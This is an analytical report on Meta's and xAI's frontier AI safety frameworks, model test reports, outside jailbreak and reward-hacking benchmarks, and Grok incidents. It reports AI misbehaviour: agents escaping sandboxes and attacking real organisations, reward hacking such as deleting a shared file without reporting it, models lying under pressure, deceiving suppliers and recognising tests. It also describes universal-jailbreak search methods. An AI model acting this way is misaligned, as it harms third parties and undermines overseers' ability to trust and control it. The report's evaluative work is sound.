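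Meta then tested its safeguards. The Meta AI system refused 98% of the BioTIER prompts, and more than 90% under each of five standard jailbreaks, far above what the framework requires. Meta also monitors for persistent misuse, but withholds most of the details to avoid helping attackers. Based on this evidence, its executives reduced the rating to moderate or lower and approved the release.

### Llama 4 and the Muse Spark models

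Meta published far less about dangerous capabilities when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The model card mentions tests of whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, but it gives no scores and names no outside organisation that ran the tests, so the Winter 2025 panel was right to complain about missing detail.

Some scores for Llama 4 did appear a year later, because Meta used the Maverick version as a comparison for Muse Spark.

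| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 85.9% | 88.4% |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 77.1% | 85.6% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 64.7% | 87.3% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 26.1% | 49.7% |

Llama 4 and its successor score almost the same on the multiple-choice biology test, and Meta says leading models have largely saturated such tests. The practical tests show a much larger gap between them. If Meta had published only the first row, Llama 4 would have looked nearly as capable as its successor.

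It's hard to know how much of this testing Meta had done before it released Llama 4. At least one of the tests in the report, on software tools for designing biological molecules, was already in use in early 2025. So Meta may have done some of the testing that seemed to be missing in 2025 without disclosing it. The delay in disclosure still mattered, because anyone could download Llama 4 in the meantime.

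The Muse Spark report runs to more than 150 pages and covers all three areas of risk. It rates the risk from cyberattacks as moderate or lower, which is easy to check against the published threshold. The model solved 70% of isolated tasks but completed none of ten full attacks. *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the outside testing company Irregular, supports this. It reports that the model solved four of six hard or expert-level tasks at least once but could not complete a full attack.

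The loss-of-control results are less encouraging. The Agentic Misalignment test gives a model acting on its own the chance to do something harmful. Muse Spark did so 47.7% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta's framework accepts a rate of up to 50%. Meta published that limit in the same month as the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the limit before it saw the score. A limit that allows harmful behavior in almost half of trials is too loose to provide much reassurance, though Meta calls its figures illustrative and open to revision.

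Apollo Research, an outside lab that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well. Meta followed up and found that this recognition affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Suspicion of being tested appeared in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% of those from Meta's internal tests, which suggests that the dangerous-capability results are more trustworthy than the results on general behaviour.

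Meta has kept publishing since then. In June it released its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, on a version that reasons for longer and uses several agents at once. Meta repeated only the most relevant tests for that version. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the same three areas as the first report, for a model that Fortune (2026) reported Meta released in July. Both reports came out after the cut-off for evidence, so neither could count towards Meta's Summer 2026 grade. An incident that Meta disclosed in August also came too late to count. Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a cyber test and broke into a real organisation's systems, and Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, complained about this in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg.

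### Missing tests and missing disclosure

Meta did not run several relevant tests, and it admits to some of these gaps. It tested its chemical and biological safeguards only against fixed jailbreaks, which use the same template for every request, and lists attacks that adapt to the model's answers as future work. This is the most serious omission, because the release depended on those safeguards. When Meta tried adaptive attacks on Muse Spark with other kinds of forbidden request, they succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark's result shows why testing with fixed templates is not enough, though it doesn't show that the Meta AI assistant would give out weapons advice, because the model was tested without the assistant's extra filters.

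Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help experts develop new biological weapons, the last of its three weapons outcomes, even though it believed the risk might be similar. Meta reasoned that this outcome is less relevant to a consumer assistant than to a product that lets outside developers connect the model to their own tools. Meta also has no human uplift trial for Muse Spark, but according to the Future of Life Institute, no other company in the Index has one for its models either.

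Other gaps look more like missing disclosure. Meta's framework says it should report what it learned from trial deployments before a release. Meta gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small share of users with some safeguards already on, but it says only that it made preliminary assessments, and promises findings for future models. In April, Meta also committed to publishing a specification of how its models should behave. It had tested Muse Spark against an internal version, but the Future of Life Institute found nothing public by June. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) had promised that the new reports would explain where its evaluations fell short. The reports explain this quite well for the tests, but less well for the decisions.

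The clearest example is the line between high and critical risk. For chemical and biological weapons, a model can be critical if it could contribute to an attack even before release, for instance if someone stole its weights. A thief could retrain the model to stop refusing, so the safeguards that justified releasing Muse Spark would offer little protection. Meta describes its security in general terms, but its chapter on these weapons doesn't explain why the model was high risk rather than critical. Meta may well have had a good reason, which it could have explained in a paragraph.

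Outsiders might have seen more if Meta had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, and signing the code is only one of ten indicators in the Index's Information Sharing domain. But developers of the most capable models who sign the code's safety chapter agree to send regulators a report on each such model and to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Meta's framework does not cover manipulation, and the Summer 2026 panel found the same gap in Meta's testing.

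## Judging xAI's safety framework and test reports

xAI signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024, as Meta did, but took fifteen months to publish a finished framework. In a draft dated 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months. It missed that deadline, as Dataconomy reported, citing a watchdog group called The Midas Project. xAI finally published its *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August 2025. It revised the text at the end of December, just before California's SB 53 took effect, and largely rewrote it in June 2026.

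The draft covered only future models "not currently in development", which excluded Grok 4. xAI (2025) dates the start of Grok 4's training to about September 2024 in a training data disclosure attached to the December version. xAI therefore had no framework that applied to Grok 4 when it released the model in July 2025. This weakens the complaint by Stelling and colleagues that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising in its framework to share test results. But the promise had little value, because it excluded every model xAI was developing at the time.

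The table compares the three finished versions.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks covered | Malicious use, loss of control | Malicious use, loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Meaning of "catastrophic" | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | No figure |
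| Limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | Fewer than 1 in 20 | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No figure |
| Limit on dishonesty in the MASK benchmark | Below 1 in 2 | Below 1 in 2 | No figure |
| Can benefits outweigh a bad test result? | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

### How the 2025 versions work

In the August version, xAI (2025) groups its measurements into three categories: how easily people can abuse the model, for example with jailbreaks; bad tendencies, such as deception; and dual-use capabilities, meaning knowledge and skills that help attackers as well as legitimate researchers.

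The section on biological and chemical weapons is the most developed. With help from outside organisations, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, xAI identified five steps at which its models should not assist: planning a weapon, getting round controls on supplies, obtaining dangerous materials, learning how to make a pathogen more harmful, and carrying out the laboratory work. AI filters check conversations for these topics and block answers about them. xAI did much less about cyberattacks, relying on its models' basic refusals because outside testers had found the models less capable than a human professional.

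xAI names four benchmarks of dangerous capability but sets no limit on any of them. Its only two numerical limits concern behaviour. Before xAI deploys a system, the system must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. xAI said in August that it planned to add more limits. It repeated the sentence in December without having added any.

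Most frameworks require stronger protection once a model develops a dangerous capability. Under xAI's 2025 rules, a model could become far better at designing viruses without triggering any new requirement, as long as it kept refusing to help. One advantage is that the limit on harmful answers applies to every model from the start, however weak. But the required protection never increases as the models improve, and refusals are little use once someone has stolen the weights. xAI claimed only that its security could stop "a motivated non-state actor", which leaves out foreign governments.

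The limit of one in 20 is stricter on paper than Meta's illustrative figure of one in five, but the two companies use different questions and xAI gives no figure for jailbreaks. The limit is also not very reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would need only 14 attempts for a better-than-even chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, however, and one answer is far from enough to build a weapon.

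xAI calls the two limits its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", so a system that fails to meet them should not be released. But xAI doesn't name anyone who would make that decision, and it adds that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risk shown by a particular benchmark. It gives the sensible example of a model with strong hacking skills, which might do more good than harm in the hands of trusted defenders, but the wording isn't limited to such cases. For an emergency after release, xAI says only that it "may" take steps such as shutting a system down.

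### What a pass on MASK would show

MASK consists of 1,000 questions and tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the tester first puts the model in a situation where lying is advantageous and records its answer, then separately asks what the model believes and compares the two. An answer counts as a lie if the model's beliefs are consistent and the answer explicitly contradicts them.

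Grok 4 scored 0.43, meaning it lied on about 430 of the 1,000 questions. It passed, as would a model that lied on 499. The true rate may be higher, because the total includes questions on which the model has no consistent belief and therefore can't lie. If there were 200 such questions, Grok 4 would have lied on 54% of the rest. xAI had also lowered the rate by adding an instruction to be honest to the system prompt.

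xAI gives no reason for choosing one in two. It is the framework's only numerical limit for loss of control, and passing it says little about that risk. A model that lies because a prompt pushes it to lie may simply be too obedient. Loss of control is more about models that deceive their developers in pursuit of goals of their own, and such a model could do well on MASK by recognising the test. xAI acknowledges in the framework that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In the limit's favour, MASK is public, so outsiders can check the result, which they can't do with the internal biology test.

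xAI made an exception to the limit almost immediately. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), on a model for programming agents, came out six days after the framework. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that xAI had treated agentic coding as outside the limit's scope, although the framework makes no exception for any type of use. xAI would hardly have needed an exception for a model that met the limit. It is also strange to exempt agents that write and run code from a rule about loss of control, since they can do more on their own than a chatbot can.

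The same critic pointed out that xAI had not said whether Grok 4 met the one-in-20 limit. The Grok 4 card reports that the model answered almost none of a broad set of criminal requests, but the limit applies to a different set of questions. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is more relevant to the limit because it reports how often the input filter misses restricted biology questions.

xAI kept the MASK limit in December but then changed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, uses a modified version of MASK. By July, xAI was using "MASK-Rectified", which does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), the company reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on this version and calls it a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result. The change in grading is defensible, since an actor reading lines isn't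 lying. But it makes the new figure impossible to compare with Grok 4's 43%, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

### Are the raters' objections fair?

Stelling and colleagues graded the August version of xAI's framework. xAI scored above the median company on identifying risks (22% vs. 16%) and analysing them (21% vs. 17%), slightly below it on governance (16% vs. 20%), and far below it on treating risks (5% vs. 21%).

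The 5% seems harsh for the biology section, which has five steps and filters, but it fits the rest of the framework. xAI offered little protection against loss of control beyond training for honesty and a system prompt instructing the model not to deceive. It also reserved the right to change its approach to safeguards. SaferAI wants companies to say in advance which protections a given level of danger would require, and xAI had not defined any levels of danger.

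METR compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found six of the nine common elements in xAI's. The three missing elements were conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, and a schedule for evaluations.

The panel for the Summer 2026 Index had the December version, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence four weeks before xAI replaced it. The Institute says in its summary that no procedure connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. Taken literally, that is too strong, since xAI presented its two limits as conditions for deployment, and METR credits it with conditions for halting a release. But these conditions are a weak procedure, because xAI names no decision-maker and can set them aside if it expects enough benefit.

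The reviewers' complaint about audits needs a similar qualification. In December, xAI added a promise of periodic audits to enforce the framework, but it assigned them to its "risk owners", the unnamed people responsible for reducing the risks. Because these audits are not independent, the criticism is right in substance.

### The June 2026 version

xAI (2026) rewrote the framework largely in the language of the European Union's code of practice. In 2025 xAI had signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright. That is the chapter that deals with severe risks, so on this point xAI accepted more outside scrutiny than Meta, which refused to sign any of it.

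Several changes are improvements. xAI's framework now covers harmful manipulation, which Meta's does not. xAI promised a full risk assessment at least once a year, and its security goal now covers insiders and state-sponsored thieves. It also committed to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines the risks are acceptable. This adds a condition for halting development and a clearer link between test results and release, which METR and the Index panel had found missing. xAI also removed the sentence about benefits outweighing a bad result.

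However, xAI does not say what level of risk is acceptable. It has removed both numerical limits, the names of the benchmarks and the five steps towards a weapon. xAI says it reviews "risk tiers" for each type of risk, but it doesn't define any. The EU code requires measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so xAI may have given regulators details that it has not published. Those details would help regulators, but not customers or raters.

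California's law requires more public disclosure. A large developer's published framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds. In December xAI stated that its framework complied with the law. The June version refers only generally to applicable laws, and it is doubtful that its few sentences on unspecified tiers are enough. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. xAI's framework is now harder to violate because it contains fewer specific promises, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

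The framework covers governance in one paragraph, which doesn't name any person or body with the power to stop a release. xAI also removed its earlier statement that employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously and with protection from retaliation. The new version mentions "employee escalation" and anonymous reporting channels, but does not promise that protection.

### From Grok 4 to the latest models

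xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out at the time. The card appeared six weeks later, on the same day as the August framework. Some of the safeguards were apparently just as late. According to the LessWrong critic, xAI seems to have added its instructions against misuse to the system prompt only in late August. The card's good refusal results depend on such instructions, so they may not describe the product that people used in July.

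xAI has been more punctual since then. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that the company tested that model before release. Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and its card followed six days later. The card for Grok 4.6 has the same date as the launch that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, 12 August. Grok 4.7, the latest model, followed in September with what Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, described as improvements in safety.

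| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card dated | 20 August 2025 | 14 July 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
| Time after launch | Six weeks | Six days | Same day |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60% (developer version), 71% (web version) | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| Dishonesty | 43% (MASK) | 0.67% (MASK-Rectified) | 1.90% (MASK-Rectified) |
| AI research tasks | Not reported | 57.1% | 61.1% |

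The Grok 4 card is short but frank. xAI tested the model on text-only virology questions and reported that it far exceeded human experts, who scored 22.1%. It called biology the area of highest concern. Because of its findings, xAI put filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products, though nothing in its framework required it to.

A year later, xAI interpreted similar scores differently. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) says that the model scores below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge and would give limited help to someone already trained. It cites the June 2026 framework for these thresholds, but that document contains none. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the expert score, so any unpublished threshold for that test must be higher still. By contrast, after Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a similar test and did well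 on tasks closer to an attack, Meta rated it high risk before safeguards. xAI's conclusion about trained people also leaves open whether the model would help someone without training, who probably has more to gain.

The reviewers also criticised how xAI tests. xAI removes its safeguards before measuring dangerous capabilities, which is good practice, but it doesn't explain whether it only switches off filters and instructions or also undoes the refusal training. Most of its biology tests are sets of questions about knowledge or laboratory problems, and they include nothing like the 44 attack-related tasks that Meta ran on Muse Spark. In the June framework, xAI lists human uplift studies among the methods it may use, but the Grok 4.6 card reports none. xAI says that outside evaluators confirmed its findings on cyberattacks, but it doesn't name the evaluators or give their results.

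The reviewers' complaint about AI research was correct when they made it, but xAI began publishing data six weeks after the Index's cut-off. The company now tests its models on 29 tasks from its engineers' daily work, such as debugging the infrastructure used for training. Grok 4.6 scored 61.1%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 52.6%. xAI also asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to make xAI's chat service more efficient. In five hours, the model tried 297 changes and proposed seven, three of which xAI now uses.

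xAI presents these results as selling points. It sets no score at which a model's ability to improve AI systems would call for extra precautions, and the June framework does not list automated AI research as a risk. The missing data that the reviewers complained about now exist, but xAI hasn't yet made them part of a risk assessment.

The newer cards give much more detail on safeguards. With its protections on, Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous biology and chemistry request in xAI's internal tests and complied with 0.04% of requests under standard jailbreaks. On StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, it complied with 3.9%, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5. xAI deserves credit for publishing a result that got worse. On xAI's own test of harmful and borderline hacking requests, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 35.7%. Such a large advantage on a company's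 own test needs outside confirmation. xAI cites one favourable outside test, by the biology software company LatchBio, in which Grok 4.6 was best at refusing disguised hazardous tasks while still completing routine work.

These results apply to only some Grok products. When xAI released Grok 4.6, it had not yet put the model in its consumer apps or on X, and it used the extra filters on only some of the products that included the model. The model also produces only text, so its perfect score at refusing requests for child sexual abuse material is not evidence about the image tools behind xAI's worst scandal.

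xAI has been unusually open about system prompts. It publishes those of its consumer products, which matters more for xAI than it would for some of its competitors, because in 2025 the prompt carried much of the burden of making Grok refuse crimes and tell the truth. The LessWrong critic could later confirm the new instructions against misuse because xAI had published them. But instructions are easy to change, as the earlier alleged tampering with them suggests. By the time of Grok 4.20, xAI was also penalising harmful tendencies during training, which is harder to undo than a line in a prompt.

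## Checking the grades against independent tests of the models

Outsiders can test a released model without its developer's help. They send it dangerous requests, or give it tasks on which it could cheat, and count how often it complies or cheats. Withholding a document or skipping a survey doesn't change the result, and neither do the chief executive's views on extinction risk. Every model also gets the same test, whereas the companies' own reports mostly use different ones. If xAI's low grades came only from poor paperwork, its models should do about as well in these tests as its competitors' models.

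### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

The most useful comparison comes from FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared Grok 4.5 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July 2026, days after Grok 4.5 launched. It did not include a Meta model.

The team prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. It then built 1,500 jailbreaks, mostly from techniques that were already public. A program combined the techniques at random for 1,000 of them, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. To save money, the team tried each jailbreak on a few requests per domain, dropped the ones that failed on more than half, and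 tried the rest on all 72.

FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. This definition is demanding but sensible, because someone planning an attack would need answers to many questions and would find a method that works repeatedly much more useful than one that works once.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
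|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's jailbreaks were universal against Grok 4.5. The dollar figure for Claude and GPT is a statistical lower bound, because the search found no universal jailbreaks, which shows only that they are rare. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI explains that the dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not market prices. Other ways of estimating the cost change the amounts but not how the models rank.

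xAI's own results look very different. In April, the company reported that jailbreaks in the user's message succeeded against Grok 4.20 only 1–2% of the time. The tests used different models and requests, so the results don't contradict each other. xAI's figure is also an average over a set of attempts, and an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works reliably.

FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already use defences against each class. If so, xAI and Google could have prevented most of these failures without new research, and it is fair to criticise the companies as well as the models. FAR.AI shared full transcripts with the affected companies, so they may have fixed some of the weaknesses since July.

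### How reliable the FAR.AI results are

An AI judge classified each answer as a success or a failure. Team members labelled 600 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 89% of them. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real successes. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76% and only just count as universal, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

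The judge checked whether an answer was specific, relevant and actionable, but nobody checked whether the instructions would work. The people who labelled the answers were experts in attacking models, not in weapons. A universal jailbreak therefore shows that the safeguards failed, but not that the model gave useful help. Outside experts partly disagreed about how harmful some of the chemistry and explosives requests were, but this matters less because all four models refused nearly all of them without a jailbreak.

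The results favour xAI only in biology. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as its predecessor or worse, and a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks cost only $24 to find. This partly fits xAI's 2025 framework, which described filters for biology and chemistry but relied on basic refusals for cyberattacks, although the filters evidently did less for chemistry.

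The zero in biology may make the model look slightly safer than it is. The automated judge missed a third of the real successes in that domain, so even a jailbreak that worked on every request might have scored about 67% and failed to count. But the same judge found ten against Grok 4.3, so the improvement is probably real. FAR.AI gives xAI too little credit for this improvement in its announcement. It writes that $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain, but in the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

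The LatchBio test that xAI cites for Grok 4.6 also suggests that the company has worked seriously on biology safeguards. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model's own reasoning about the purpose of the task, whereas other developers' models relied mostly on separate filters. In viral engineering tasks, for example, Grok would help neutralise a virus but not redesign one. It also did as well as before on LatchBio's other biology benchmarks.

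xAI points out that Grok was the only system in that test to score above 50% both on refusing hazardous tasks and on completing routine ones. But a model could do that while still carrying out almost half of the hazardous tasks, so Grok's lead is less impressive in absolute terms.

### The trackers launched in December 2026

xAI has replaced Grok 4.5 twice since July. A newer source is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December with 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

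One of the benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios and ran each variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7, the latest xAI model, cheated in 50.9% of runs. Only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often, in 62.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. Four open-weight models had rates between 16.6% and 44.1%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as the developers of open-weight models near the bottom, in *Агенти OpenAI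 та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Z.ai also ranks above xAI in the Index.

With only 25 scenarios, the scores are very uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between Grok 4.7 and the leaders is far too big to be due to chance, but the 12-point gap between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash might be.

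Cheating on a task may be a warning sign, though it is not itself a catastrophe. Faisal notes that in research Anthropic published in August, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But a good score offers only limited reassurance. OpenAI had the best reward-hacking score less than five months after its agents, while taking a cybersecurity test in July, escaped their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Its newer models may well behave better, but 25 scenarios are too few to rule out a rare and serious failure.

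Gray Swan has also tested 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and it reports the chance that a single attempt gets past them. This is 5.7% in chemistry and 6.2% in biology for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The tracker's front page shows no figures of this kind for Grok or Meta's Muse Spark, and Faisal's account of the launch gives no result for any Meta model.

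Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some evidence suggests this hasn't led it to inflate their scores. Gray Swan is developing more benchmarks with Nvidia, yet it reported that an Nvidia model was the easiest of 24 to break in its November competition.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, launched its own Safety Index on the same day. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaks. A model scores higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar but harmless ones, and the refusals count for more. The firm tests closed models through the developers' own services. It runs open-weight models without extra safety filters, since someone with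 bad intentions could do the same.

This design corrects an important fault in simpler tests, but the launch article presents the scores in charts and gives no written figure for Grok or Muse Spark. The first version also leaves out non-consensual sexual images, which Artificial Analysis plans to add later, so it cannot show whether xAI has fixed the problem behind Grok's worst scandal.

### Comparing the tests with the Index

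The table sets the overall grades from the Summer 2026 Index beside the two sets of test results that include Grok.

| Company | Overall grade and rank | Cost of a universal jailbreak, July 2026 | Reward hacking, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+, 1st | Over $14,000 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C, 2nd | Over $14,000 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | C, 3rd | $278 | 8.0–19.5% (Gemini 4 models), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
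| Meta | D+, 4th | Not tested | None reported |
| xAI | F, 7th | $58 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

FAR.AI's order is consistent with the Index's. This supports the Index only weakly, since a random ordering of four companies with a tie for first would match one time in twelve.

The gaps between the companies in the Index don't match those in FAR.AI's test. In the Index, Google DeepMind is only 0.27 points behind OpenAI and 1.36 points ahead of xAI. In FAR.AI's test, Google falls in the same group as xAI. An attacker could get past Gemini's safeguards for a few hundred dollars, though someone relying on the Index would expect those safeguards to be nearly as strong as GPT's.

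The mismatch remains in the Current Harms domain, which is supposed to cover behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave both Google DeepMind and OpenAI a C there. The mismatch is partly due to timing, since the Institute stopped collecting evidence almost six weeks before FAR.AI ran its test. But the domain also covers watermarking, user privacy and military use. The Institute lists strong watermarking among Google's achievements, although watermarking doesn't prevent jailbreaks.

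The benchmarks may be another reason. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) criticises several widely used safety benchmarks for sending a model only one message, since a real attacker can continue the conversation. One of them, TrustLLM, is among the four sets of benchmarks in Current Harms. When Cisco tried both single-message and multi-message attacks, the success rates for Gemini 3 Pro differed by 55 percentage points, the largest gap of any model it tested. Cisco sells AI security products and benefits from finding weaknesses, but this finding would help explain how Gemini could score reasonably well on standard benchmarks and still be easy to break.

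Google DeepMind may still deserve its overall grade, since five of the six domains concern matters such as governance, planning and disclosure, and Google may be better at those than xAI. But Gemini's result shows that decent practices on paper don't guarantee strong safeguards, and that the gap between xAI's F and Google's C is a poor guide to how well the two companies' models resist attack.

Google's position also depends on which hazard is tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

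For xAI, the tests mostly support a low grade. They weaken the excuse that the company is just bad at publishing, because two outside groups found serious problems in different models with different methods. But Grok does not do worse than its competitors in every test, and in one its conduct was hard to distinguish from that of models whose makers did not get a failing grade. In September, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Grok hid duplicate shipments as a matter of written policy, Claude invented price histories, and GPT kept goods it had not paid for.

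Meta's D+ has no comparable check. Irregular measured Muse Spark's hacking ability and Apollo Research studied whether it recognised tests, but neither tried to break the safeguards of several companies' models under the same conditions. Meta's own reports suggest that its safeguards against weapons requests are good when attackers use fixed jailbreaks. A test like FAR.AI's could confirm this. Until someone runs one on a Meta model, Meta's lead over xAI in the Index is based mainly on documents and the record of harm.

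### Risks the tests leave out

FAR.AI did not measure how often models refuse legitimate requests, so a model that refused everything would match Claude Fable 5's perfect result. FAR.AI also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's answers, so even the two strongest models may be vulnerable to a more patient attacker. A company can compensate for imperfect refusals by detecting and banning people who send many hostile prompts, but a count of successful jailbreaks does not measure how well it does this.

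These tests also can't measure how well a company protects its model weights, and if the weights were stolen, the robustness that FAR.AI measured could provide very little protection. The Index is not much better at assessing weight security.

Tests of public products also don't cover the models that a company uses internally, sometimes before release and without the usual safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's survey includes three questions about internal use, which xAI did not answer. Internal use has practical consequences at xAI, which let an early version of Grok 4.6 propose changes to its chat service and adopted three of them. If that version took shortcuts as often as Grok 4.7 does, xAI would have depended heavily on its engineers to check the work carefully.

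## Checking the record of incidents at xAI and Meta

Incidents show how well a company's controls work when nobody has arranged a test. They are messy evidence, because the press prefers lurid stories, popular products attract more trouble, and a company's account of its own failure tends to be kind to the company. Four questions make them easier to compare:

1. What failed: the model, its instructions, a filter, a written policy, or the people in charge?
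2. Which control should have caught the problem before it did harm?
3. How fast did the company respond?
4. Did the same kind of failure happen again?

The last question matters most. Any company can have an incident, but if the same weakness causes another after the company has announced a fix, the fix was inadequate.

### The unauthorised prompt changes of February and May 2025

Grok has its own app and also replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, when a user tags its account. xAI bought X in March 2025 and has since been responsible for both the chatbot and the place where its mistakes are most visible. Anyone who can edit Grok's system prompt can change what millions of people read, without retraining the model.

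In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out. The problem was xAI's process rather than the model, because one person could change Grok's instructions without a second person's approval.

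On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account on X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the next day that the change broke its policies and bypassed its review process. It promised to publish its prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

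xAI reacted quickly both times, and neither change did much harm. Publishing the prompts was a real improvement, but a review process that one employee can bypass at three in the morning is closer to a convention than a control.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Less than eight weeks later, Grok posted a stream of antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an unusually specific statement quoted by The Post Millennial, xAI said the trouble began at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, when it updated code "upstream" of the Grok account, meaning software that prepares the model's input. The update brought back old instructions that xAI had stopped using.

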